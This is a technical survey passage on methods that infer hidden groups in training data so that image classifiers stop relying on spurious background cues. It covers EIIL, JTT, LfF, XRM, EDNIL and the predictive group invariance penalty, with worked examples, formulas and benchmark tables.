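Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, the scene matches the bird in 80% of images, and the reference model uses only the scene. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, meaning it is right as often as its probabilities imply. Its score is then $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for water scenes and $-1.39$ for land scenes, so it gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8 on water and 0.2 on land.

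| Image | Score $z_i$ | Probability of "waterbird" | $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.39 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| Landbird on land | −1.39 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| Landbird on water | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.11 |
| Waterbird on land | −1.39 | 0.2 | 1.11 |

The value of $d_i$ depends only on whether bird and scene agree. In a random split, 80% of each group has the value −0.28 and 20% has the value 1.11, so both averages and the penalty are zero. Splitting by agreement gives averages of −0.28 and 1.11, and the penalty is $0.08 + 1.23 = 1.31$. No split gives a larger penalty, because each group's average must lie between −0.28 and 1.11 and the two groups together must average zero.

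The search finds this split by gradient ascent from random values of $q_i$. If the first group happens to start with slightly more than its share of disagreeing images, its average is a little above zero and the other group's is a little below. Near this starting point, each $q_i$ then changes roughly in proportion to $d_i$ times the difference between the two averages. It rises for every disagreeing image and falls for every agreeing one, so the initial imbalance grows until the groups separate. Each step uses only the stored scores, so the search takes little compute. On Waterbirds, the reference model and 20,000 steps of inference added 0.4% to a training time of 4.7 hours.

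Creager and colleagues prove a more general version for binary features and labels. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting by agreement violates IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible. In the example, every water scene in one group shows a waterbird and every water scene in the other shows a landbird, so no classifier that uses only the scene can classify both groups correctly.

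### Results on coloured digits and birds

The main test used CMNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues' two-class dataset of coloured digits, which differs from Ahmed and colleagues' Coloured MNIST. Digits from 0 to 4 form one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that reads every shape perfectly is about 75% accurate. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the assigned label, whether or not that label is correct, in 80% of one training group, 90% of the other and 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 85% in training and 10% in testing.

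Creager and colleagues removed the labels identifying the two training groups, then ran EIIL with IRM as the final step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3 | 13.8 |
| IRM with the recorded groups | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| EIIL | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| ERM on grey digits | 75.3 | 72.6 |

EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the recorded groups, although the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. This is plausible because the recorded groups differ only slightly in how often colour matches the label (80% and 90%). Splitting the images by whether colour and label agree raises that difference from 10 percentage points to 100, while shape still matches the label about 75% of the time in both groups.

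On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL with Group DRO as its final step, and 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups. Average accuracy hardly changed. EIIL had put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred group.

The reference model for Waterbirds trained for a single epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Models that trained for longer gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM picks up the background early. The form of the penalty may also contribute, because once a network fits every training image, every $d_i$ is close to zero and the penalty is nearly the same for every split.

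Part of EIIL's benefit comes from the sizes of the groups. IRM adds up the groups' average losses, so an image in a small group counts for more than one in a large group. With a perfect split of Waterbirds, each minority image would count 19 times as much as each majority image. To separate this effect from that of the penalty, Creager and colleagues used census records, resampled so that the relationship of race and sex to income in training was reversed in testing. Most of EIIL's gain on these records came from finding the right groups. It scored 79.8% on the test records, compared with 69.2% when it kept its groups but dropped the penalty, and 17.6% when it kept the penalty but used random groups.

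### One small network per class

In EIIL every image has its own $q_i$, so the search can treat any hard image as an exception. Ahmed and colleagues instead compute this probability with a small network that takes the reference model's features as input. Images with similar features then tend to receive the same group, and the split should follow a feature that the reference model has learned. The network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. Ahmed and colleagues also limit how sharply its output can change from one input to another, because otherwise it could memorise the hard images.

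They train a separate network for each class, which they report worked better in preliminary experiments. This also prevents the groups from merely reproducing the labels. Putting all the waterbirds in one group and all the landbirds in the other would also make the meaning of a water scene differ completely between groups, but it would not identify which images are exceptions. In the worked example, the penalty for that split would be zero, so the gradient search would avoid it.

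Other versions of the method can fail in the same way. On a large dataset of online comments, Creager and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a simpler rule that separates the reference model's errors from its correct answers. Their tuning procedure selected a reference model that gave every comment the same label, so the inferred groups were just the two classes. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but rebalancing the classes must explain the gain, since the groups contained no information about a spurious cue.

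Ahmed and colleagues pause ERM after one epoch, train the small networks for 100 steps, and assign each image to its more probable group. They then continue training the same classifier with an invariance penalty, whereas EIIL starts again with a new one. Their partition accuracy, which measures how well the inferred groups match the true majority and minority groups, was as follows:

| Dataset | Partition accuracy (%) |
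|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 97.26 ± 0.71 |
| COCO-on-Colours | 98.22 ± 1.05 |
| COCO-on-Places | 80.43 ± 1.41 |

The majority group makes up 80% of each dataset. If partition accuracy is the share of images placed in the right group, putting every image in the majority group would score 80%, and the result on COCO-on-Places is hardly better. The partition could still be useful. For example, one that found half of the minority images and wrongly added 12% of the majority images to the inferred minority group would score 80.4%. About half of that group would be true minority images, compared with a fifth of the whole dataset. The accuracy figure alone therefore can't show whether a partition is informative.

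The lower accuracy is understandable, because photographic scenes vary more than plain colours, and the network may not have learned them well after one epoch. Ahmed and colleagues also tried clustering the images by their loss, which worked less well, possibly because a high loss does not show which feature caused it. Random partitions did much worse. Ahmed and colleagues had designed the small network on Coloured MNIST, using true group labels for 20 validation images per class.

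### When the reference model relies on the right feature

EIIL treats whatever the reference model relies on as spurious. Creager and colleagues tested the effect of this by varying the share of wrong labels in CMNIST. In every version, colour matched the label in an average of 85% of the training images, but shape matched it more often when fewer labels were wrong. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the recorded groups. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

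If only 5% of the labels are wrong, shape matches the label 95% of the time, so ERM learns shape, and the images that the reference model gets wrong are the mislabelled ones. The search puts them all in one group. Shape is always wrong in that group and always right in the other, while colour matches the label 85% of the time in both. A method that keeps stable features will therefore drop shape and keep colour. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a rule that used only colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise.

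Lin and colleagues built a dataset, MCOLOR, in which this reversal is harder to notice. It adapts their two-feature example to images of digits, with colour instead of shape as the stable feature. Colour matches the label 85% of the time throughout, while shape matches it 75% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. The table compares test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
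|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM with the recorded groups | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

As in that example, nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the two cases, so EIIL treats both datasets in much the same way, splitting by colour and learning the shape. Learning the shape is right for CMNIST but badly wrong for MCOLOR, where plain ERM would have been fine. The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues shows that no refinement using only pooled images and labels can remove this risk in general.

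MCOLOR is artificial, but similar cases are fairly common in photographs. If a network already recognises the birds and mostly ignores the scene, it will make its mistakes on mislabelled, blurred or unusual birds. Splitting the data by those mistakes then trains the next network to treat the bird as an unreliable cue.

A test on Waterbirds suggests that a less biased reference model can hurt EIIL there too. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.6% for EIIL and 72.8% for ERM. They had merged the original training and validation images before setting a tenth aside for validation. By the image counts given earlier, bird and scene agree in 86% of the merged data, compared with 95% of the usual training set, so their reference model probably relied less on the scene. EIIL's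 results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5.4 points.

Huang and colleagues also varied how long the reference model trained. EIIL scored 95.8% on their validation images with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but its accuracy on the test groups differed greatly between the two. When validation images share the training correlation, validation accuracy can therefore be higher with the worse reference model.

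### Using a first model's mistakes

In the worked example, splitting the images by agreement also separates the reference model's correct answers from its errors. On CMNIST, Creager and colleagues found that sorting the images by errors alone worked as well as the gradient search, with a test accuracy of 69.0%. The simplest way to find minority images is therefore to collect the ones a biased model misclassifies.

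*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model by ERM for a limited time and lists the training images that it gets wrong. It then trains a second model, without an invariance penalty, on the full dataset with each listed image repeated a fixed number of times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO with the true groups.

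The error list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. Liu and colleagues' other figures imply that about a quarter of it was landbirds on water and about half was waterbirds on water. The waterbirds on water are majority images. They were probably on the list because waterbirds are the rarer class, so the first model tended to predict "landbird" when the image was unclear.

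These apparent mistakes were useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every listed image with a random one from the same combination of bird and scene, it stayed at 86%. JTT seems to work by changing how much each combination counts, including the balance between the two classes, and it seems to matter little which images from each combination are listed.

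As in EIIL, the first model has to stop training at the right time. JTT did well on Waterbirds when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. EIIL used a single epoch. The difference presumably comes from other training settings, so no single stopping time works for every setup. Refreshing JTT's list every 10 epochs during training lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, probably because the second model's mistakes reflect the original bias less and less.

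### Training a biased and a debiased model together

Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method, trains both models at once and makes the first one more biased on purpose. If the first model gives the correct label a probability $p_B$, its loss is

$$\frac{1 - p_B^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_B^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an image on which $p_B$ is 0.9 and 0.20 for one on which it is 0.1. The first model therefore learns mostly from images that it already gets right, which strengthens whatever rule it learned first.

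The second model, which gives the correct label a probability $p_D$, trains with cross-entropy and weights each image by

$$\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}.$$

Suppose $p_D$ is 0.5. An exception with a $p_B$ of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.77, while a typical image with a $p_B$ of 0.95 gets 0.07. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LfF reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, well below JTT.

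On CMNIST with $q = 0.7$, Creager and colleagues found that LfF scored 90.0% on the test images but only 15.0% on the training images. Reading the shapes perfectly gives 75% on the test images. The second model had given the exceptions so much weight that it learned the opposite colour rule, which works on the test set because the colours there are reversed. With $q$ close to zero, the test accuracy was 30.6%. A method can therefore overcorrect for a spurious cue without learning the object.

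### Clusters, twins and several heads

GEORGE looks for hidden subclasses instead of errors. It clusters the images of each class by a trained model's scores and passes the clusters to Group DRO as groups. On Waterbirds, the clusters would ideally separate waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land. On CMNIST, GEORGE scored 12.8%, no better than ERM. Creager and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused this, because GEORGE assumes that all the images in a useful group share one label.

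Methods that use a model's errors on its own training images to find exceptions to a spurious correlation miss the exceptions the model has memorised, because it no longer gets them wrong. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training two networks, each on a random half of the images. Every image is then new to one of the networks, which can't have memorised it.

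The two networks would still learn something about the birds, so XRM makes them more biased as they train. At each step, it looks at the label that the network which has not trained on an image would give it. If $p$ is the probability of that label and there are $C$ classes, XRM replaces the image's training label with it with probability

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

For two classes, this probability is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0 when $p$ is 0.5. A label that already matches the prediction stays the same. But if one network confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird, the other will probably learn to call it a landbird too. The labels therefore shift from describing the bird towards describing the scene. At the end, XRM assigns an image to the minority group if either network disagrees with its original label. XRM chooses the settings that changed the most labels,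 which requires no group labels.

Group DRO reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with XRM's groups and 86.5% with the human labels. Across seven datasets, it averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with the human labels, but this advantage comes entirely from a dataset of coloured digits, whose human-labelled groups differ only in how strongly colour predicts the label. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for the human labels. XRM's groups were also less useful with cruder methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues only balanced the groups by reweighting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with the human labels.

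XRM's success on coloured digits depends, like EIIL's, on the assumption that the easy cue's relation to the label is less stable than the harder cue's. If the easy cue's relation were the stable one, as in MCOLOR, the two networks would presumably come to rely on that cue and XRM would mark the wrong images.

EDNIL, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses one network with several output layers, or heads, that share the same features. Each training image goes to the head that predicts its label best, and that head then trains on it. On Waterbirds, one head could learn that water means "waterbird" and another that water means "landbird", and the images would divide accordingly. EDNIL alternates this step with training an invariant classifier, and penalizes groupings for which that classifier's loss differs between groups. Another term keeps the groups from matching the labels. Without that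 term, accuracy on shifted census records fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, close to ERM's 40.7%. On the researchers' version of Waterbirds, EDNIL reached 78.6% in the worst group. They also found it less sensitive than EIIL to how long the initial model trained.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids early stopping by looking for fragile predictions in a fully trained network. The method blurs each training image and records whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, the label changed for about 70% of images in both minority combinations, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule that still works on blurred images, but memorises the exceptions individually.

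Blurring removes a bird's fine detail but leaves the scene's broad colours, so a network that had learned to recognise the birds themselves might also change its answer on minority images. The method could therefore work even if Kumar's explanation is wrong. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 were real exceptions. An invariance penalty could still use such groups, because the scene matches the bird in 63% of the flagged images and 98% of the others. Kumar instead rebalanced the groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset.

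The table compares the methods' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent. The last column shows what share of the gap between ERM and training with true groups each method closed.

| Method | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL, original test | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 76 |
| EIIL, merged data | 72.8 | 68.6 | 83.2 | −40 |
| EDNIL, merged data | 72.8 | 78.6 | 83.2 | 56 |
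| LfF | 72.6 | 78.0 | 91.4 | 29 |
| JTT | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75 |
| XRM with Group DRO | 66.4 | 88.1 | 86.5 | 108 |
| Blurring | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 | 82 |

The rows come from studies that differ in their networks, final steps and access to group labels for tuning, so small differences between them mean little. The two rows for EIIL show how much the set-up matters. For the same dataset, the more recent *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels even for tuning, and 89.9% for Group DRO with true groups.

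Inference can be much less reliable on other data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a model's predictions. SpRAy's labels for minority groups were sometimes only 20% accurate, and correction methods usually worked worse with its labels than with the true ones. Researchers still use clustering, as in *Let Samples Speak* (2025).

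Even when the inferred groups are accurate, the result depends heavily on the training method that uses them. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran EIIL on coloured digits and found that over 95% of its group assignments agreed with the true ones. Training with those groups gave an average test accuracy of 58.5% with IRM, 68.2% with Group DRO, and 72.6% with their own method, which discourages the last layer from using the directions in which a class's features differ between groups. The last two figures varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so their order is uncertain, but IRM performed poorly even though the groups were almost entirely correct.

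## Matching average predictions across inferred groups

Ahmed and colleagues propose a penalty called predictive group invariance (PGI) for use with the inferred groups. For each class, it compares the network's average predictions in the two groups. If the network gives "boat" an average probability of 0.95 for boats on beaches but only 0.40 for boats elsewhere, it is probably using the beach to recognize boats, and the penalty is large.

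For class $c$, let $P_c(k)$ be the average probability that the network gives to label $k$ over the majority images of that class, and $Q_c(k)$ the same average over the minority images. PGI compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_c = \sum_k Q_c(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_c(k)}{P_c(k)}.$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the divergences of all the classes, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

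$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \ell(\theta, w) + \lambda \sum_c D_c.$$

Suppose there are three labels and the first is correct. The majority average is $P = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02)$ and the minority average is $Q = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$. The three terms of the sum are −0.346, 0.860 and 0.631, so the penalty is about 1.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the minority average improves to $(0.85, 0.09, 0.06)$, the penalty falls to about 0.07.

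Conditional MMD, the class-by-class feature matching described earlier, penalises even harmless differences between the groups, such as a different mix of species. PGI is less strict and allows such differences as long as the network recognises each species equally well. It also does not need an adversary, a second network that some feature-matching methods train to guess an image's group. Adversaries tend to make training unstable.

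### The order of the two averages

The divergence is not symmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the first example would give 0.70 instead of 1.15. Ahmed and colleagues put $Q$ first because the background makes the majority images easy to classify, so $P$ tends to be confident and correct while $Q$ is spread out and often wrong. In this order, the penalty is severe wherever $Q$ gives a label some probability and $P$ gives it almost none, so reducing the penalty lowers $Q$'s probability for those labels.

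The difference grows as the majority becomes more confident. If $P$ sharpens to $(0.998, 0.001, 0.001)$ while $Q$ stays at $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$, the penalty rises to 3.06. With the order reversed, the penalty would be 0.90, and for this $Q$ it could never exceed 0.92, however confident the majority became.

The penalty is meant to move the minority average towards the majority average, but the formula also allows the reverse. In the first example, the penalty falls by 0.03 if one percentage point of $Q$ shifts from the second label to the first, and by 0.10 if one point of $P$ shifts from the first label to the second. Only the ordinary loss stops the network from closing the gap by lowering its confidence on the majority images, which may be one reason why PGI lowers accuracy on ordinary test images.

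### Why the penalty leaves the last layer alone

PGI treats the last layer $w$ as fixed when calculating the penalty's gradient, so the penalty updates only the feature extractor $f_\theta$, while the ordinary loss still updates both. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights in $w$, which would make every prediction less confident without changing the features the network detects. With $w$ fixed, the features have to change. Ahmed and colleagues expect this to strengthen the features that the minority images share with the majority, such as shape, and to weaken colour. The extractor could still shrink all its features together, though the ordinary loss discourages that.

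Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening of a Bayesian Neural Network*, instead freeze the features of a trained network and adjust only its classification layers. They report that adjusting the whole network made both accuracy and fairness drastically worse. The two choices are compatible if the right one depends on when the adjustment begins. Stone and colleagues start from a trained network, which has probably learned something about the objects, whereas PGI starts after one epoch, when the network's features are likely to be weak.

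Timing also matters because PGI's penalty, like the earlier ones, can fall to zero for a network that follows assigned colours and otherwise uses shape. The case for PGI therefore depends on what happens during training. Networks learn colour sooner than shape, so as they approach this mixed rule, they improve faster on the majority than on the minority, and the penalty is high. A network that uses shape for all images can improve on both groups at about the same rate. Ahmed and colleagues offer this as an intuition for regularised networks, not a theorem. A network that memorises its minority images would also bring the two averages together.

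### The resemblance to equalised odds

Creager and colleagues point out that PGI is closely related to equalised odds, a criterion from research on fair classification. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a predictor as satisfying equalised odds if its prediction is independent of a protected attribute once the true outcome is known. For example, a lender's model would have to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every demographic group, and the same share of unreliable ones. PGI's requirement is similar, with the inferred group replacing the protected attribute and the object's class replacing the outcome.

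IRM compares the labels of images with the same features across groups, while PGI compares the average predictions for images with the same label. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) gives a reason to expect PGI's comparison to help under distribution shift. In tasks where the label causes the features, as a bird's species causes its appearance, a predictor that satisfies equalised odds keeps the same loss when the spurious correlation changes. In practice, methods that aim for a constant loss also come close to satisfying equalised odds.

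PGI is weaker than equalised odds because it matches only average probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives every majority boat a probability of 0.7 for "boat", but gives 70% of the minority boats a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0. Both averages are 0.7 and the penalty is zero, yet the network recognises all the majority boats and only 70% of the minority ones. This gap shrinks as the averages approach 1, because the network must then classify almost every image correctly. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, likewise treat average probabilities as a relaxed version of the rates that criteria like equalised odds compare.

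Even exact equalised odds on the training images would not cover systematic shift, because the training set has no boats in canyons to compare.

### Results on the three datasets

Ahmed and colleagues compared PGI with nine other training methods on Coloured MNIST, COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places. They ran each method five times, adding each penalty after the first epoch and gradually raising its strength. The example commands in their released code set $\lambda$ to 50 or 100 for PGI. On the two COCO datasets, the penalty reaches full strength only at the end of the 200 epochs. Each batch from these datasets holds about 43 images per class, about nine of them from the minority, so each estimate of $Q$ is rather noisy.

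The table gives percentage accuracy under systematic shift. "Reweighting" means giving the majority images less weight in the loss, without an invariance penalty. Half of the validation images used to choose settings showed systematic shift, which favours every method with settings to choose.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | COCO-on-Colours | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.72 | 1.10 | 29.18 |
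| IRMv1 | 55.19 | 2.11 | 28.78 |
| REx | 71.18 | 2.69 | 29.56 |
| Group DRO | 79.17 | 43.24 | 31.83 |
| Reweighting | 84.85 | 49.12 | 30.37 |
| Class-wise IRMv1 | 61.09 | 1.74 | 30.06 |
| Class-wise REx | 80.01 | 29.75 | 29.12 |
| Class-wise Group DRO | 81.14 | 42.10 | 28.16 |
| Conditional MMD | 97.86 | 27.36 | 35.86 |
| PGI | **98.48** | **51.62** | **36.25** |

PGI has the highest average on each dataset, but not always by a clear margin. It leads reweighting by 2.5 points on COCO-on-Colours, where the spread between runs is 3.1 points for PGI and 1.6 for reweighting. It leads conditional MMD by 0.4 points on COCO-on-Places, which is also within the spread. PGI's good results on all three datasets are better evidence for it, since each of its close rivals falls well behind on at least one.

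IRMv1 helped on the digits but had almost no effect on the COCO datasets, perhaps because its penalty shrinks too quickly there. With two labels, if the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.999 on majority images and 0.99 on minority images, the PGI penalty is 0.014 and the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0022. When these probabilities reach 0.9999 and 0.999, PGI's penalty shrinks tenfold, to 0.0014, but IRMv1's shrinks more than fortyfold, to 0.00005. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for a small penalty, but not for one that shrinks faster as the network fits its training images.

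Group weighting is a possible confound on Coloured MNIST and COCO-on-Colours. For PGI and conditional MMD, Ahmed and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss within each group before combining the groups, so each minority image counted about four times as much as a majority image. This weighting cannot explain much of PGI's gain on COCO-on-Colours, because IRMv1 and REx weight the groups in the same way and gained almost nothing there. On COCO-on-Places, the averaging hurt both PGI and conditional MMD, and Ahmed and colleagues left it out.

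### The price on ordinary test images

On Coloured MNIST the gain was nearly free, since PGI's in-distribution accuracy was 99.05%, compared with 99.60% for ERM. On COCO-on-Colours it was not:

| Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.57 | 26.81 | 1.10 | 5.47 |
| IRMv1 | 91.61 | 32.30 | 2.11 | 5.81 |
| Group DRO | 43.06 | 41.32 | 43.24 | 20.05 |
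| Reweighting | 42.42 | 47.56 | 49.12 | 18.15 |
| Conditional MMD | 89.87 | 55.02 | 27.36 | 8.82 |
| PGI | 78.23 | 55.57 | 51.62 | 18.84 |

PGI lowered in-distribution accuracy by 12 points, while reweighting lowered it by 48 and achieved a similar result under systematic shift. Group DRO scored about the same in all three conditions, as a network that did not use colour would, but it recognised fewer than half of the objects. Reweighting and Group DRO both put most of the weight on the minority group, which has only 160 images per class, probably too few to learn the objects from.

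Conditional MMD kept nearly all of its in-distribution accuracy and matched PGI on new colours. Its accuracy halved when the colours belonged to other classes, so the network must still have connected those colours with labels. PGI's accuracy dropped 4 points between the same two tests, compared with 26 for ERM.

However, the PGI network still used colour. If it recognised objects on the minority colours about as well as on new ones, it must have been right on roughly 84% of the majority test images to reach 78.23% overall. It was thus still nearly 30 points more accurate when objects appeared on their assigned colours. The penalty compares the groups only on training images, where the network can make the averages match by memorising some of the exceptions.

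On COCO-on-Places, Ahmed and colleagues also ran PGI and conditional MMD with the true groups in place of the inferred ones.

| Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.06 | 45.25 | 29.18 | 9.21 |
| Conditional MMD, inferred groups | 79.64 | 49.44 | 35.86 | 9.80 |
| Conditional MMD, true groups | 75.05 | 47.88 | 37.40 | 10.76 |
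| PGI, inferred groups | 75.00 | 46.10 | 36.25 | 11.12 |
| PGI, true groups | 70.63 | 48.11 | 42.69 | 12.56 |

Using true groups instead of inferred ones raised PGI's accuracy under systematic shift from 36.25% to 42.69%, nearly doubling its gain over ERM, while conditional MMD improved by only 1.5 points. True groups also reduced PGI's in-distribution accuracy further, to 70.63%. A classifier could reach 82.2% from the scene alone, so PGI was misclassifying some images that the scene was enough to classify correctly. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the deployed classifier encounters recombined scenes.

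### Recognising an unfamiliar object

In the anomaly test, a random ranking scores about 10%. On Coloured MNIST, ERM scored 7.70%, conditional MMD 78.32% and PGI 89.42%. PGI and conditional MMD differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy under systematic shift, so the anomaly test detects differences in confidence that don't show up in accuracy.

The results on the COCO datasets are much weaker. PGI reached 18.84% on COCO-on-Colours, slightly below Group DRO, and 11.12% on COCO-on-Places, barely better than chance. To do well, a network has to be more confident about known objects on new backgrounds than about unknown objects, such as a motorcycle on a beach. The PGI network classified only 46% of the known objects on new backgrounds correctly on COCO-on-Places, so it could hardly be more confident about them.

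### Why the gains shrink

PGI improved on ERM under systematic shift by 60 points on Coloured MNIST, 51 on COCO-on-Colours and 7 on COCO-on-Places. The first two datasets use the same nine assigned colours, and the inferred groups were about equally accurate, but the objects differ. Photographed dogs and trucks are harder to recognise than digits, and there are only 800 training images of each. PGI's 51.62% accuracy on COCO-on-Colours may therefore reflect how little the network could learn about the objects as much as any remaining use of colour.

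The second and third datasets use the same kinds of object but different backgrounds. The gain was smaller with scenes partly because ERM already did better with them (29.18%) than with plain colours (1.10%), which left less room for improvement. Judging by the results with true groups, errors in the inferred groups account for another 6 points. The rest is harder to explain. A plain colour probably affects a few features that the network can weaken with little effect on object recognition. A beach or a forest consists of edges and textures, and the features that respond to them may also help to recognise a boat or a bird, so weakening them would make the objects harder to recognise too.

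Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, repeated the test on COCO-on-Places with true groups and a different network, a ResNet-18. As in the earlier test, PGI raised accuracy under systematic shift, from 35.6% to 42.7%, and lowered in-distribution accuracy, from 84.9% to 77.5%. Reweighting and Group DRO, with the same true groups, brought no improvement. The paper's own network, which can stop at an early layer and favours small regions of the image, scored 43.4% under systematic shift and 84.0% in-distribution without using any groups.

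### From composites to photographs

Only the background changes between the tests, so the composites are good evidence that matching predictions can reduce reliance on it. They are weak evidence of how much PGI would help with ordinary photographs, where backgrounds are usually less distinctive and exceptions less clear-cut. Ahmed and colleagues call their experiments exploratory and leave real datasets to later work.

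Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that two groups may be too few when images contain several cues, as ordinary photographs often do. Suppose 90% of boat photographs show a beach and 80% show a blue sky, independently of each other. The reference model relies mostly on the beach, so the groups separate boats on beaches from boats elsewhere. The sky is blue in 80% of each group, so its relation to the label looks stable, and an invariance penalty does not discourage the network from using it. Two groups are enough on Coloured MNIST, which has a single cue of equal strength for every digit.

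Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with two spurious cues, a colour and a patch. A model that ignored both cues could reach at most 75% accuracy. When they chose settings using shifted images, ERM scored 54.5% and PGI with the usual two groups scored 64.3%. They then split the images into finer groups by the reference model's predictions, until those predictions no longer indicated the label within a group, and balanced the labels across groups. This raised PGI's accuracy to 67.3%.

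Li and colleagues ran the published PGI code with inferred groups on several other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the spread over three runs where they report it.

| Test | Ordinary training | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in places unlike those in training (BAR) | 51.9 ± 5.9 | 65.2 ± 1.3 |
| Age of faces that break a link between age and gender | 51.0 | 55.2 ± 5.3 |
| Blond hair, worst group | 37.9 ± 1.1 | 40.9 ± 6.4 |
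| Type of scene, on photographs from another collection | 79.3 ± 0.3 | 74.1 ± 1.9 |
| Digits with two spurious colours | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 54.3 ± 4.0 |

Only the first gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The drop on scenes may come from the inferred groups. That task had no known spurious cue built into it, so the reference model may have relied on features worth keeping, and a penalty across its groups would then discourage the use of those features. On the digits, Li and colleagues blame inferring groups only once, early in training, because a network can pick up a second cue later. Their method keeps updating the groups and reached 72.0%.

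The gain on BAR is also uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues measured an improvement from 51.3% to only 53.6%, though they used different training settings and formed the groups differently, putting the 20% of images with the highest loss in one group. They also describe BAR's training photographs as containing no exceptions to the usual pairing of action and place. If so, the inferred groups must differ in some other way.

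## Choosing settings without systematically shifted validation images

PGI multiplies its penalty by a number $\lambda$, which developers choose by training a network with each candidate value and comparing the networks on held-out images. They can't use the training loss to choose, because adding a penalty can never lead to a lower ordinary loss than minimising that loss alone, so the best $\lambda$ would always be zero. Ahmed and colleagues tried 17 values between 0.0001 and 100,000, each with three speeds for raising the penalty to full strength, for a total of 51 settings.

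If the held-out images are a random part of the training data, they contain the same correlation between object and background. With 80% of them in the majority group,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.8\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.2\,a_{\text{min}},$$

where $a_{\text{maj}}$ and $a_{\text{min}}$ are the accuracies in the two groups. A stronger penalty that costs one point in the majority group has to gain more than four in the minority group before it looks like an improvement. For a random sample of the Waterbirds training data, it would have to gain more than 19. Ordinary validation therefore tends to favour the network that relies on the background.

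### What different held-out images reveal

Systematically shifted images, such as boats in canyons, are the most informative for validation because a network that relies on the background misclassifies them. But a developer who has such images could also train on some of them. Recombining the colours of the minority digits was enough to make even ERM succeed. Ahmed and colleagues kept all validation images out of training so their results would be comparable, but noted that developers would normally add them to the training data.

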